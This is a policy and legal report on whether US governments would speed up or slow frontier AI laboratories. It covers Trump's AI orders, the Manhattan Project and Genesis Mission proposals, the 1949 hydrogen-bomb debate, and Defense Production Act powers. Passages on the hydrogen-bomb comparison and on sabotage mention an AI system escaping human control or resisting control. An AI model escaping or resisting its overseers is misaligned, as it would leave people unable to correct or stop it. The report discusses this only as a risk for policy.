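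The plan recommends a binding safety rule in another field. Any institution that receives federal money for scientific research would have to order synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers, and the rule would be enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The plan recommends no similar requirement for frontier laboratories.

In the international pillar, the White House tries to protect the American lead by holding China back. It recommends checking the location of advanced chips to catch smuggling, and new export controls on parts for chip-making machines. If these controls lengthen the lead, they also give American laboratories more room to slow down before a rival catches up. The plan does not make that connection and treats the controls as a way to win.

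### What the plan leaves out

None of the plan's recommendations requires or forbids a particular pace of research at a private laboratory. The plan has no target date for a more capable model, no minimum level of research spending, no waiting period between models and no limit on automated research. Even its goals for the government are "nonbinding", as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery wrote in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*.

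A column in Insurance Journal, *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), criticised the plan for another omission, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. The plan does not discuss recursive self-improvement either, so it takes no position on whether laboratories should keep people in charge of AI research. That problem was more distant when the plan was published in July 2025, since Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research even in early 2026.

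America's AI Action Plan comes closer to taking a position when it discusses release decisions. Officials wrote that whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer". A laboratory could argue that its training schedule should be up to the developer for the same reason. An official who wanted the laboratory to go faster could cite Trump's statement at the front of the plan, which calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national-security imperative. The plan doesn't settle the disagreement because the officials who wrote it assumed that companies would race once the government got out of their way.

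The plan gives no sign that the White House was considering compulsion at the time. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to demand information from AI developers, but the plan's recommendations list the act only as one of several ways to invest in manufacturing technologies.

### The December 2025 order on state laws

The White House had promised in the plan not to interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. Trump took a harder line on 11 December, when he signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He described the United States as being in a race with adversaries for "supremacy", and argued that 50 sets of state rules made compliance difficult, particularly for start-ups.

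The order gave several officials new tasks:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to create a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and to make states that had them ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.
- Agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state agreeing not to enforce such laws.
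- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Trump's advisers had to draft a bill for Congress that would override state laws at odds with his policy.

The bill could not override lawful state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. The exceptions did not include rules on the safety of frontier models. The order did not itself strike down any state law, but it put safety-disclosure laws at risk by requiring the Commerce Secretary to look for laws that might unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information.

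A slow laboratory could still follow the strictest state's rules voluntarily, but it could no longer be confident that those rules would continue to bind its competitors. The national reporting standard could help the slow laboratory, since every company would have to meet it. But Trump wanted a "minimally burdensome" framework, so a strong standard was unlikely.

### What Washington has carried out

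The clearest progress by late 2026 was on measures that Trump could start with a signature. The government's *AI Action Plan* web page lists three orders he signed the day the plan came out, and other steps followed.

| Recommendation in the plan | Action |
|---|---|
| Export American AI to allies | Executive order, July 2025 |
| Speed up data-centre permits | Executive order, July 2025 |
| Buy only AI models free from ideological bias | Executive order, July 2025 |
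| Invest in AI for science | Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025 |
| Discourage burdensome state AI laws | Executive order, December 2025 |
| Evaluate Chinese models | CAISI test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 |
| Evaluate American frontier models with their developers | Executive order setting up a voluntary process, June 2026 |

Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) places the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research, in the same series of actions as the plan and the December order. Rosen and O’Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* describes the June 2026 process as a way for developers to work with the government on their models' security. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary too.

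An executive order is only the start of implementation. In the permit order, for example, Trump told agencies to move faster, but the order is not evidence that any data centre opened sooner. The table shows that Trump ordered agencies to speed up construction or weaken state laws, but relied on companies to cooperate on the safety of American frontier models.

### Do light rules help a careful laboratory?

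The administration argues that companies know their own technology and should decide how to develop it, so rules should be light. Without detailed regulation, a laboratory spends less time on paperwork and can test a model for longer than any law would require, or abandon it, without asking an official. At the plan's launch, Vance said, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders," Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pre-training run supports this view, since no federal rule prevented it.

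The argument about start-ups is weaker, at least against Biden's reporting rules, which applied to models and computing clusters far beyond the budget of most new companies. It is more convincing against 50 state laws, which could each impose separate duties on a small firm.

Critics of voluntary caution reply that a company's freedom to be careful does little good if its competitors use the same freedom to overtake it. Amodei's proposal for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days is meant to solve this problem. The best models on Epoch AI's index have recently improved by about 14 points a year. If two American laboratories are level and improving at that rate, and only one stops for 90 days, it falls about 3.5 points behind (14 × 90/365). A law that made both stop would keep them level and give both time for safety work.

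Voluntary checks have a similar weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that the June 2026 process could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. It adds that participants might face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. A careful laboratory could therefore take on work and scrutiny that a less careful one avoids.

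The critics have the better argument about pace. Light rules let a laboratory slow down, but they don't reduce what it loses to competitors by doing so. However, a badly designed common rule would slow every American company at once, including those doing useful safety work. An American law would also leave Chinese laboratories free to continue, and officials who see AI as a race for dominance would probably raise that objection first.

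## What would a Manhattan Project for AI be, and would it override cautious scientists?

A Manhattan Project for AI would be a state-funded crash programme to reach very advanced AI before a rival does. The U.S. Army ran the original project, which built the atomic bomb, but universities and companies such as DuPont did much of the work under contract. A modern version could work the same way, with the government hiring frontier laboratories instead of taking them over. Researchers could then slow the programme only if their contracts, or the officials who signed them, gave them that power.

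### What the commission asked for

Trump's 2025 policies left the pace of research to companies. Two months before he returned to office, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had called for something much more forceful. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

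The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched an ordinary professional at every kind of mental work would arguably meet the first description but not the second. The definition therefore leaves unclear when a crash programme would be finished, and officials using it could stop at human level or continue far beyond it.

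The commissioners named no sum of money. They asked for two powers:

- Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually approves spending a year at a time, so longer contracts would let companies plan expensive construction around a steady income.
- The Defense Secretary would give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". This is the highest rating in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules that let the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

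The rating could put a cautious laboratory at a disadvantage. In a hypothetical case, a chip maker can produce 50,000 advanced chips a quarter, and two laboratories have each ordered 50,000. One has joined the programme, so its order carries a DX rating. The other has declined because its staff want more time for safety tests. The first laboratory receives all its chips in the first quarter, and the second waits until the next. The cautious laboratory falls three months behind in computing power, even though no official has told it to train faster.

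Companies inside the programme would face more direct pressure. The commission wanted them to work "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", and its recommendation includes no safety condition and no procedure for a researcher who wants to postpone a training run. Congress could add both in the law, but under the commission's wording, a contractor that asked for more time would be asking the government to relax the programme's main aim.

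### Was there evidence of a Chinese race to AGI?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission set out its evidence in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its full report. The chapter documents serious Chinese ambitions. In 2017, China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. By one estimate cited in the chapter, state-led investment in Chinese chip-making had exceeded $150 billion since 2014. China's armed forces were buying AI for drones and intelligence work, although the main figures came from a sample of 2020 contracts that the commissioners called dated.

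The commissioners' evidence also put the United States well ahead. American companies led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and three of them held 67% of the world's cloud-computing market. More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers had told the New York Times that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said at least two years. Most later estimates put the gap at four to nine months, so the commissioners were right to think the lead was not secure.

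But a Chinese government that wants to lead in AI is not necessarily trying to build AGI. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the report does not support this, and mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States pursue it. China could have had a secret programme, but the commission should have offered some evidence that China was pursuing AGI before asking Congress to start a race.

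The commissioners also criticised the kind of state direction they were recommending. They wrote that China's state-led innovation had produced the inefficiencies common in centrally planned economies, and cited researchers who found that most of China's government investment funds fell short of their ambitions. But state support had helped Chinese companies dominate batteries and electric cars. The recommendation doesn't explain why an American programme would repeat the successes and avoid the waste.

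### What Congress did

Congress took a more modest step. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that would have required the Defense Secretary to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. A similar measure went into the annual defence policy act. House and Senate negotiators agreed to call the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

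The act became law on 18 December 2025. According to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must meet every quarter, assess where AI is heading, analyse its risks and rivals' progress, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Lawfare adds that the members are senior defence officials and that their job includes planning for systems such as AGI.

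This group studies AGI and has no legal mandate to build it. Its report could still affect the pace of research. If the members concluded that China was close to AGI, supporters of a crash programme would have the evidence that the commissioners lacked in 2024. If they concluded that the main danger was losing control of American systems, a laboratory that wanted to slow down could cite the Pentagon's own planners.

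### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, a year after the commission's report, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The same day, the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) instead described the programme as inspired by the Apollo Program.

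The Energy Secretary runs the Genesis Mission, and the president's science adviser provides general leadership. The mission is compared to the Manhattan Project partly because the Energy Department took over much of that project's legacy, including its national laboratories. The order requires the department to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that joins its supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models trained for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories.

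The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls this a "closed-loop" system, in which the results of one experiment guide the next. For example, a researcher looking for a better battery material might give the system a target. An AI model proposes 200 candidate recipes, robots make and test 20 of them overnight, and the model uses the results to choose the next 20. People choose the problem but no longer have to plan every experiment. The Energy Department (2025) said it wanted to double the productivity of American science.

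Trump's order does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Energy Secretary had to list at least 20 national challenges in fields that included manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors, but not general-purpose AI. Private companies can take part through research agreements that set out who owns the discoveries and how partners share data and models. The order does not require companies to join, or require those that do to train their own models sooner.

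The mission could speed up frontier AI indirectly. Its platform must be able to support large-scale model training, and better semiconductors would help every laboratory. Trump also listed "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" among the expected results. But these effects would take time and are by-products of a science programme.

| | Manhattan Project | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
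|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | AGI before rivals | Faster scientific discovery |
| In charge | U.S. Army | Executive branch, with a priority rating from the Defense Secretary | Energy Secretary |
| Money | About $2 billion at the time | Multiyear contracts, no sum named | Whatever Congress makes available, no sum named |
| Role of private companies | Contractors | Contractors with priority for supplies | Partners by agreement |

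The order sets no budget, and several of its tasks depend on money from Congress. Its deadlines run from the day Trump signed it. The list of challenges was due within 60 days, in January 2026. The department had 270 days, until late August, to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. The first annual report to the president was due by 24 November 2026 and had to cover measurable scientific advances. Meeting these deadlines would show progress on the platform, but would not show whether American AI laboratories had sped up.

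### The hydrogen bomb, 1949

Neither the commission's proposal nor the Genesis Mission has shown whether a government would override scientists who wanted to hold back. The closest historical test came in 1949. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb that August, sooner than many American officials had expected. The physicist Herbert York recalls the tension of the time in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. In the previous two years, Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin, and Mao Zedong's forces had won the civil war in China.

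After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, reviewed all its work and considered whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". An ordinary atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use such a bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its atoms fused and released far more energy. According to a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, one Super could obliterate an estimated 100 square miles or more.

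The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), for an opinion on building the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. Eight of its members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none of them endorsed a high-priority programme to build the bomb.

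They supported other nuclear weapons, and the same report urged the government to study how to produce more material for atomic bombs and to develop more battlefield weapons. Their objections to the Super were technical and moral. The design needed tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, and only a full explosion could show whether it worked. Even so, they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Once the bomb worked, its power would have no natural limit, since engineers could keep adding cheap deuterium.

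Oppenheimer and five others signed a majority opinion that the hydrogen bomb "should never be produced", because its danger to humanity far outweighed any military advantage and it might become a weapon of genocide. They also addressed the argument that the Soviet Union might build one first. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from trying, and that if the Soviets used the weapon, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. They hoped that American restraint would set an example.

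In a separate statement, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi urged the president to call the weapon wrong and invite other nations to promise not to build it. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test if another country broke the promise. Like the majority, they relied on atomic bombs for retaliation. Their proposal was closer to arms control than the majority's, since the American commitment would depend on the Soviet response.

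Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, including the physicist Edward Teller and Atomic Energy Commission member Lewis Strauss, thought the Soviet Union could probably build one too. They argued that the United States could not safely live with a Soviet monopoly on a weapon hundreds of times more powerful than its own, and that if the Soviets did build it, American restraint would only have given away the lead. Opponents of an AI slowdown now reason the same way about China.

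Scientists advised very strongly against the hydrogen bomb, and the members of the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that they could not make the final decision themselves. Within three months of the scientists' advice, on 31 January 1950, Truman overruled them and announced that work on the bomb would continue.

### Were the scientists right?

York concluded that the committee had been basically correct. The dates of the later tests give some support to both sides. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, three years after the committee's five-year forecast. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a more advanced one, closer to the American design, in November 1955. The American lead was only nine months if measured to the 1953 test, but three years if measured to the 1955 test, in which case the United States could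 have delayed a year or two and still been first.

American restraint might not have persuaded the Soviet Union to stop. Soviet physicists had been working on hydrogen-bomb designs since 1948, before Truman decided to pursue the bomb. The best argument of the American scientists who opposed it was that the United States did not need to be first, because it already had enough atomic bombs to deter an attack. Truman had to decide without knowing how far the Soviets had got. A government deciding whether to accept a slowdown in AI would have a similar problem, since public tests leave out a rival's unreleased models.

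The case also suggests that a government needs scientists' labour more than their approval. Fermi called the Super "an evil thing" in October 1949 but later helped with calculations for it at Los Alamos. Others refused to work on the bomb, and the programme went on without them. Oppenheimer's opposition later became part of the case against his security clearance. At the 1954 hearing, excerpted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, a lawyer asked whether he had opposed only a crash programme. He answered no, and said the majority opinion had "opposed the program". He also said the committee had told the Atomic Energy Commission that this opposition could not be permanent and unqualified.

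### How a private AI laboratory differs

A frontier laboratory is in a stronger position than Oppenheimer's committee. The committee could only advise, and the government already owned the bomb programme, so Truman did not have to take anything from a private company or force it to work. Anthropic's managers can postpone a training run without asking the president, and a government that disagreed would have to persuade, pay or compel them.

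In 1949, though, no private competitor could have built a hydrogen bomb if Truman had refused, and the committee noted that the weapon had no known use outside war. If one AI company slows down today, others can carry on, because advanced AI makes money. A government that wants faster AI may therefore not need a crash programme, since it can buy from whichever laboratory is willing to go faster.

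Laboratories are also asking for much less than the committee's majority, which wanted the country never to build the weapon. A pause of six weeks, or a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, would only delay the more capable model. An official who would reject permanent restraint could accept a delay that short, particularly if the American lead were closer to nine months than to four.

The United States could build a hydrogen bomb, keep it in storage and never use it. An AI system that escaped human control could cause harm while the laboratory was still developing it, so building it first is a less reliable form of protection. If the danger is real, the scientists' case for caution is stronger now than it was in 1949. But nobody in 1949 doubted that a working hydrogen bomb could destroy a city, whereas officials today dispute whether advanced AI would resist control. A president can more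 easily dismiss a warning when experts disagree about it.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), published four months after the commission's report, makes the main strategic objection to a Manhattan Project for AI. It argues that a state that openly tries to dominate the world through superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

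As in *The Manhattan Trap*, a rival has reason to attack because it fears both the project's success and a loss of control. It may also have the means. Hackers could damage software or slow a training run, and spies could corrupt the work from inside. A desperate enough state could fire missiles at the data centres.

Once both sides understand this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, and each should hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. MAIM relies mostly on denial, meaning that the state that starts the project fails to get what it wanted, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on punishing a nuclear launch with a nuclear attack in return.

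Katzke and Futerman treat the risk of an attack as a drawback of racing, while Hendrycks and his co-authors think that risk could keep the peace if states manage it carefully. They say they are not calling for attacks on foreign AI facilities, just as analysts who described mutual assured destruction were not calling for nuclear war. They contrast their approach with proposals to seize a monopoly through superintelligence, or for a single actor to use advanced AI to destroy the world's AI chips.

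How well the threat of sabotage deters a state depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed and how much the state wants the prize. Suppose a state values success at V and would lose C if a rival wrecked its project, and sabotage works with probability p. On average, the state gains by going ahead if (1 − p)V > pC, or p < V/(V + C). If the prize is worth twice the possible loss, sabotage has to work more than two-thirds of the time to deter the project. If the prize is worth 20 times the loss, it has to work more than 95% of the time. A government that believes superintelligence would bring permanent dominance is therefore the hardest to deter, and also the most likely to start a crash programme.

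### Criticisms of deterrence by sabotage

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race but identifies several weaknesses. The most basic is that sabotage would probably slow AI development but not stop it permanently, because a laboratory can repair its systems, restore a backup and start again.

If both sides were holding each other back, both would develop AI more slowly, which is close to what cautious laboratories say they want. But the delay would be much less useful than one from postponing a training run, because researchers recovering from a cyberattack have to find the intruder and rebuild damaged systems when they could otherwise be testing the existing model and checking earlier work.

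Sabotage could also start a war. The target might not know whether an attack was a limited attempt to delay one training run or the start of a larger attack. A particular concern in *Against racing to AGI* is what would happen if AI projects became so well protected against hacking and other sabotage that a missile strike was the only remaining threat. The paper calls this situation dangerously unstable. A government would have to choose between allowing its rival's project to continue and bombing another country's territory.

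Deterrence by sabotage conflicts with efforts to prevent theft. It works best when projects stay somewhat vulnerable, but no laboratory or government wants to leave its own project exposed. Laboratories need strong security to keep foreign spies from stealing their models' weights, and many of the same measures would keep saboteurs out. A state-run programme would worsen the conflict if it moved the work to guarded military sites, because a rival would see the added protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

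A rival would also need to know when to act. A nuclear test or a missile launch is a clear event, but satellites cannot show a shift to automated AI research. A rival that waits for certainty may act too late, but one that acts on suspicion may attack a laboratory doing ordinary commercial work.

The objection is still strong against the commission's version of a Manhattan Project. The original was secret, at least officially. If Congress publicly debated and funded a programme with the stated purpose of "racing to and acquiring" AGI, China would learn what the United States intended and roughly when to worry. The Genesis Mission gives a rival much less reason for alarm, since its stated purpose is scientific research.

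Supporters of a crash programme can reply that private laboratories are already targets, and that the government could defend them better than companies can defend themselves. That is a good argument for government help with security, but the government can provide that help without setting a deadline for AGI. Companies can also reduce the danger themselves, because a rival would have less reason to attack a laboratory if the rival could see that people were in charge of its research.

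## Could a government legally order a laboratory to train faster?

A crash programme could hire willing companies, but if a laboratory refused to join, or slowed down when officials wanted it to hurry, the government would need a law that let it give orders. Export-control directives can stop a company from sharing a model but cannot make it build one. The closest thing to such a law in the United States is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950.

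The Defense Production Act (DPA) clearly lets the government require a laboratory to fill government orders first for a product it already sells. It probably does not let the government force a laboratory to train a model that the laboratory has decided to delay. No court has ruled on the question, though, and officials can pressure a laboratory without winning the legal argument.

### The parts of the act that survive

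Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, during the Korean War. Four of its seven parts, called titles, lapsed in 1953, leaving Titles I, III and VII, according to Nicastro's (2024) testimony for the Congressional Research Service. The lapsed titles included Title II, which had let the president requisition property, and Title V, on labour disputes. The DPA therefore no longer gives the president a general power to seize a company or settle a dispute with its workers.

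### Title I: priority orders, compelled contracts and allocation

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the powers to compel companies. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), distinguishes the routine power to have government orders filled first from much broader powers that courts have hardly tested.

The DX rating that the U.S.-China commission proposed for AI suppliers relies on the government's power to put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. Officials call any government order with this priority a rated order. If a laboratory's servers were full, for example, it would have to answer the Air Force's requests before a bank's. Agencies regularly buy software and computer services this way, and Rozenshtein considers the power well established.

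The broader powers let the president make any capable company accept a contract and carry it out. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs. During the Korean War, the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. During the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to domestic production. Presidents had otherwise barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, which Rozenshtein cites.

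The president may also have to make two formal findings: that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I. However, the statute requires them for controls on a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so the government could argue that an order to a single laboratory does not need them.

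### Title III: financial incentives

Under Title III, the government offers loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of things the country needs for defence, and companies can decline them. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes the Trump administration's spending from a $1 billion fund that Congress created in July 2025. The awards include $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for improvements to 13 coal-fired power plants.

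Money like this would do little to hurry a laboratory that had slowed down out of caution. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, so the whole $1 billion fund equals about a quarter of one percent of that. The money could matter more to a smaller competitor that wanted to go faster but lacked the power supply or chips.

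### Title VII: information and agreements

Title VII contains the DPA's definitions and its power to collect information. President Biden relied on that power for the AI reporting rules that Trump revoked. A government could use it again to ask a laboratory why it had postponed a training run, but not to order the run to start.

Section 708 of Title VII could even help laboratories slow down together, because it protects competitors from antitrust law when they act under an agreement that the president has initiated. Before such an agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must decide that it is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive arrangement would work, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. Trump has used the section twice in his second term, for munitions and nuclear energy. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense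 Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that officials wanted arms companies to discuss supply-chain problems with one another.

A president who believed that badly controlled AI threatened national defence could, in principle, sponsor a joint pause in the same way. The laboratories could not start the process themselves. Mondaq notes that no published court decision defines how far the protection goes.

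### Did Congress renew the act in 2026?

Congress extended the Defense Production Act for ten weeks and left its powers unchanged. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, and a later extension ran out on 30 September 2026.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the draft for a temporary spending law, changed that date to 11 December 2026 and left the rest of the act unchanged. Large majorities in both chambers passed the spending law, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). His administration was still announcing DPA awards in late October.

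Another lapse would prevent agencies from signing new rated contracts. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's guide to the 2025 lapse, adds that agencies could arguably still place new orders under rated contracts they had already awarded, so a laboratory with such a contract might receive orders even after the act expired. A few sections never expire, including the one on voluntary agreements (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025).

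Congress has also considered a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, which would extend the act to September 2031 and limit Title I to formally declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. The limit would be only a modest obstacle to an order about AI, because the president can declare a national emergency himself.

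*Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) would add a version of the reform to the annual defence bill. It contains the same limits but would also let officials waive regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If AI counted as a critical technology, officials could waive the regulation that currently gives a laboratory its best grounds for refusing an order.

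### Does the act cover products that a company does not make?

Rozenshtein thinks the strength of any order to a laboratory depends on whether the government can demand a product that a company does not already make, and on whether the particular order is for an existing product or a new one.

Federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have held that the government can require companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that if Congress had wanted to grant this power, it "ought to be clearly stated in the law", and that the law does not clearly state it.

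A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c), partly supports Baker. It lets a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. But this protection applies "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", in Rozenshtein's summary, so the government could remove it for a particular order. The company would then have to argue that the statute itself does not authorize such an order.

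It can be hard to decide whether a product is new. If the government wants an existing model without the developer's limits on military use, officials can argue that this is the same model on different terms. The developer can reply that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks both arguments are reasonable, but that the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government. He finds a demand to retrain a model easier to classify, because the result looks much more like a new product.

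### A hypothetical order to start pre-training

A hypothetical laboratory plans to start pre-training its next model on 1 November. In October its managers postpone the run by six weeks to finish safety tests on the current model. The Defense Secretary believes that a Chinese laboratory is only four months behind and sends the company a rated order. The order requires the company to start pre-training within ten days, use at least 80% of the chips it had reserved for the run, and deliver the finished model by 1 April. The company already sells the Pentagon access to its current model, but has never promised to deliver the next one.

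The government's legal position would depend on what it demanded:

| Demand | Existing or new product? | Government's position |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the Pentagon's requests to the current model first | Existing | Strong |
| Give the Pentagon priority on the next model once it is on sale | Existing by then | Strong |
| Supply the current model without its usual limits on use | Disputed | Uncertain |
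| Start pre-training the next model by a set date | New | Weak |
| Let AI systems run more of the research with less human review | Not a product at all | Very weak |

An order to automate research would be the hardest to defend, because it would change how the company works, and Title I mainly covers what companies supply and to whom.

### The government's argument

Government lawyers would probably begin with the DPA's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. Pre-training is a way of developing a model, and the laboratory does it regularly. They could add that the data centre is a facility, and that the president may allocate facilities on conditions he chooses.

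They could also argue that the order changes only when the company trains the model, since the company had already designed it, reserved the chips and decided to train it. The most common use of Title I is to change the sequence in which a company does its work.

The history of the DPA supports a broad reading. Farber (2026) writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government", as one might expect from a wartime law. Judges also tend to be cautious about rejecting a president's assessment of a military threat.

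### The company's reply

The laboratory would answer that it sells access to finished models, not training runs, and that the next model would not yet exist on 1 November. The order therefore requires an item the company does not supply, so Baker's reading of the statute applies.

The laboratory's lawyers could also reject the comparison with ordinary priority orders, which put the government's order ahead of another customer's. Here no other customer is waiting, because the company has chosen to leave the chips idle or use them for tests. The Pentagon would be overruling the company's decision about whether the product is ready to build, which is a much larger intrusion than changing who receives it first.

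The delivery date would give the laboratory another defence. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier should not accept a rated order for a date it cannot meet, and should instead offer the earliest date it can. The laboratory could reply that mid-May is the earliest it can deliver a model it considers safe. The government would then have to persuade a judge that the safety tests were unnecessary, which is harder than showing that a factory has spare capacity.

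The answer could be different if the laboratory had already signed a contract to deliver its next model by, say, 1 April. The government could then demand that it give that contract priority. A laboratory that wants to keep control of its pace should therefore be careful about accepting delivery dates for models it has not yet trained.

### Major questions and the Apple precedent

The company's best argument may be the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear permission from Congress before they let the executive use an ambiguous law to make decisions of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

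The doctrine has less force against the DPA than against most laws, because Congress plainly meant to let presidents direct parts of the economy. The government would argue that this gives it all the authority it needs. The company would reply that rationing copper is very different from deciding when a private company builds one of the most powerful technologies in the world. It could add that Congress told its new Pentagon committee to study artificial general intelligence but did not authorise anyone to speed up its development.

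A partial precedent comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer." The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure and gives no power to direct industry. Rozenshtein still thinks courts may hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

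On balance, the laboratory would have the stronger legal argument against an order to start pre-training. This judgement is less certain in a war or after a major AI-enabled attack, when a court might read the words "necessary or appropriate" more broadly.

### Would free speech protect the laboratory?

A laboratory could also claim that the order violates the First Amendment, which generally prevents the government from making people express views they reject. If decisions about training are editorial choices, forcing a company to remove a model's safety restrictions could compel it to express values it opposes. The Supreme Court recognised in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) that some choices about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression. But several justices questioned how far this principle extends, and Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled for AI.

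The claim is weaker against an order about pace. An official who orders a run to start on 11 November dictates when the company trains the model, not what values the model should have. The company could strengthen its claim if the order also required it to skip the training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise, a court would probably treat the order as regulation of business conduct.

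### Penalties and the route through the courts

Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable under the act by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Davidson's proposal would raise the maximum fine to $100,000. The fine is trivial for a frontier laboratory, but its executives would take the threat of prison seriously. The government could also ask a judge for an injunction ordering the company to comply. A company that ignored the injunction could face much larger fines for contempt of court.

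Charlie Bullock, an analyst who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thinks a company in this position would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. Such an order temporarily suspends a government action while a court considers it, and judges can sometimes grant one within days. The company would have to show that it was likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair.

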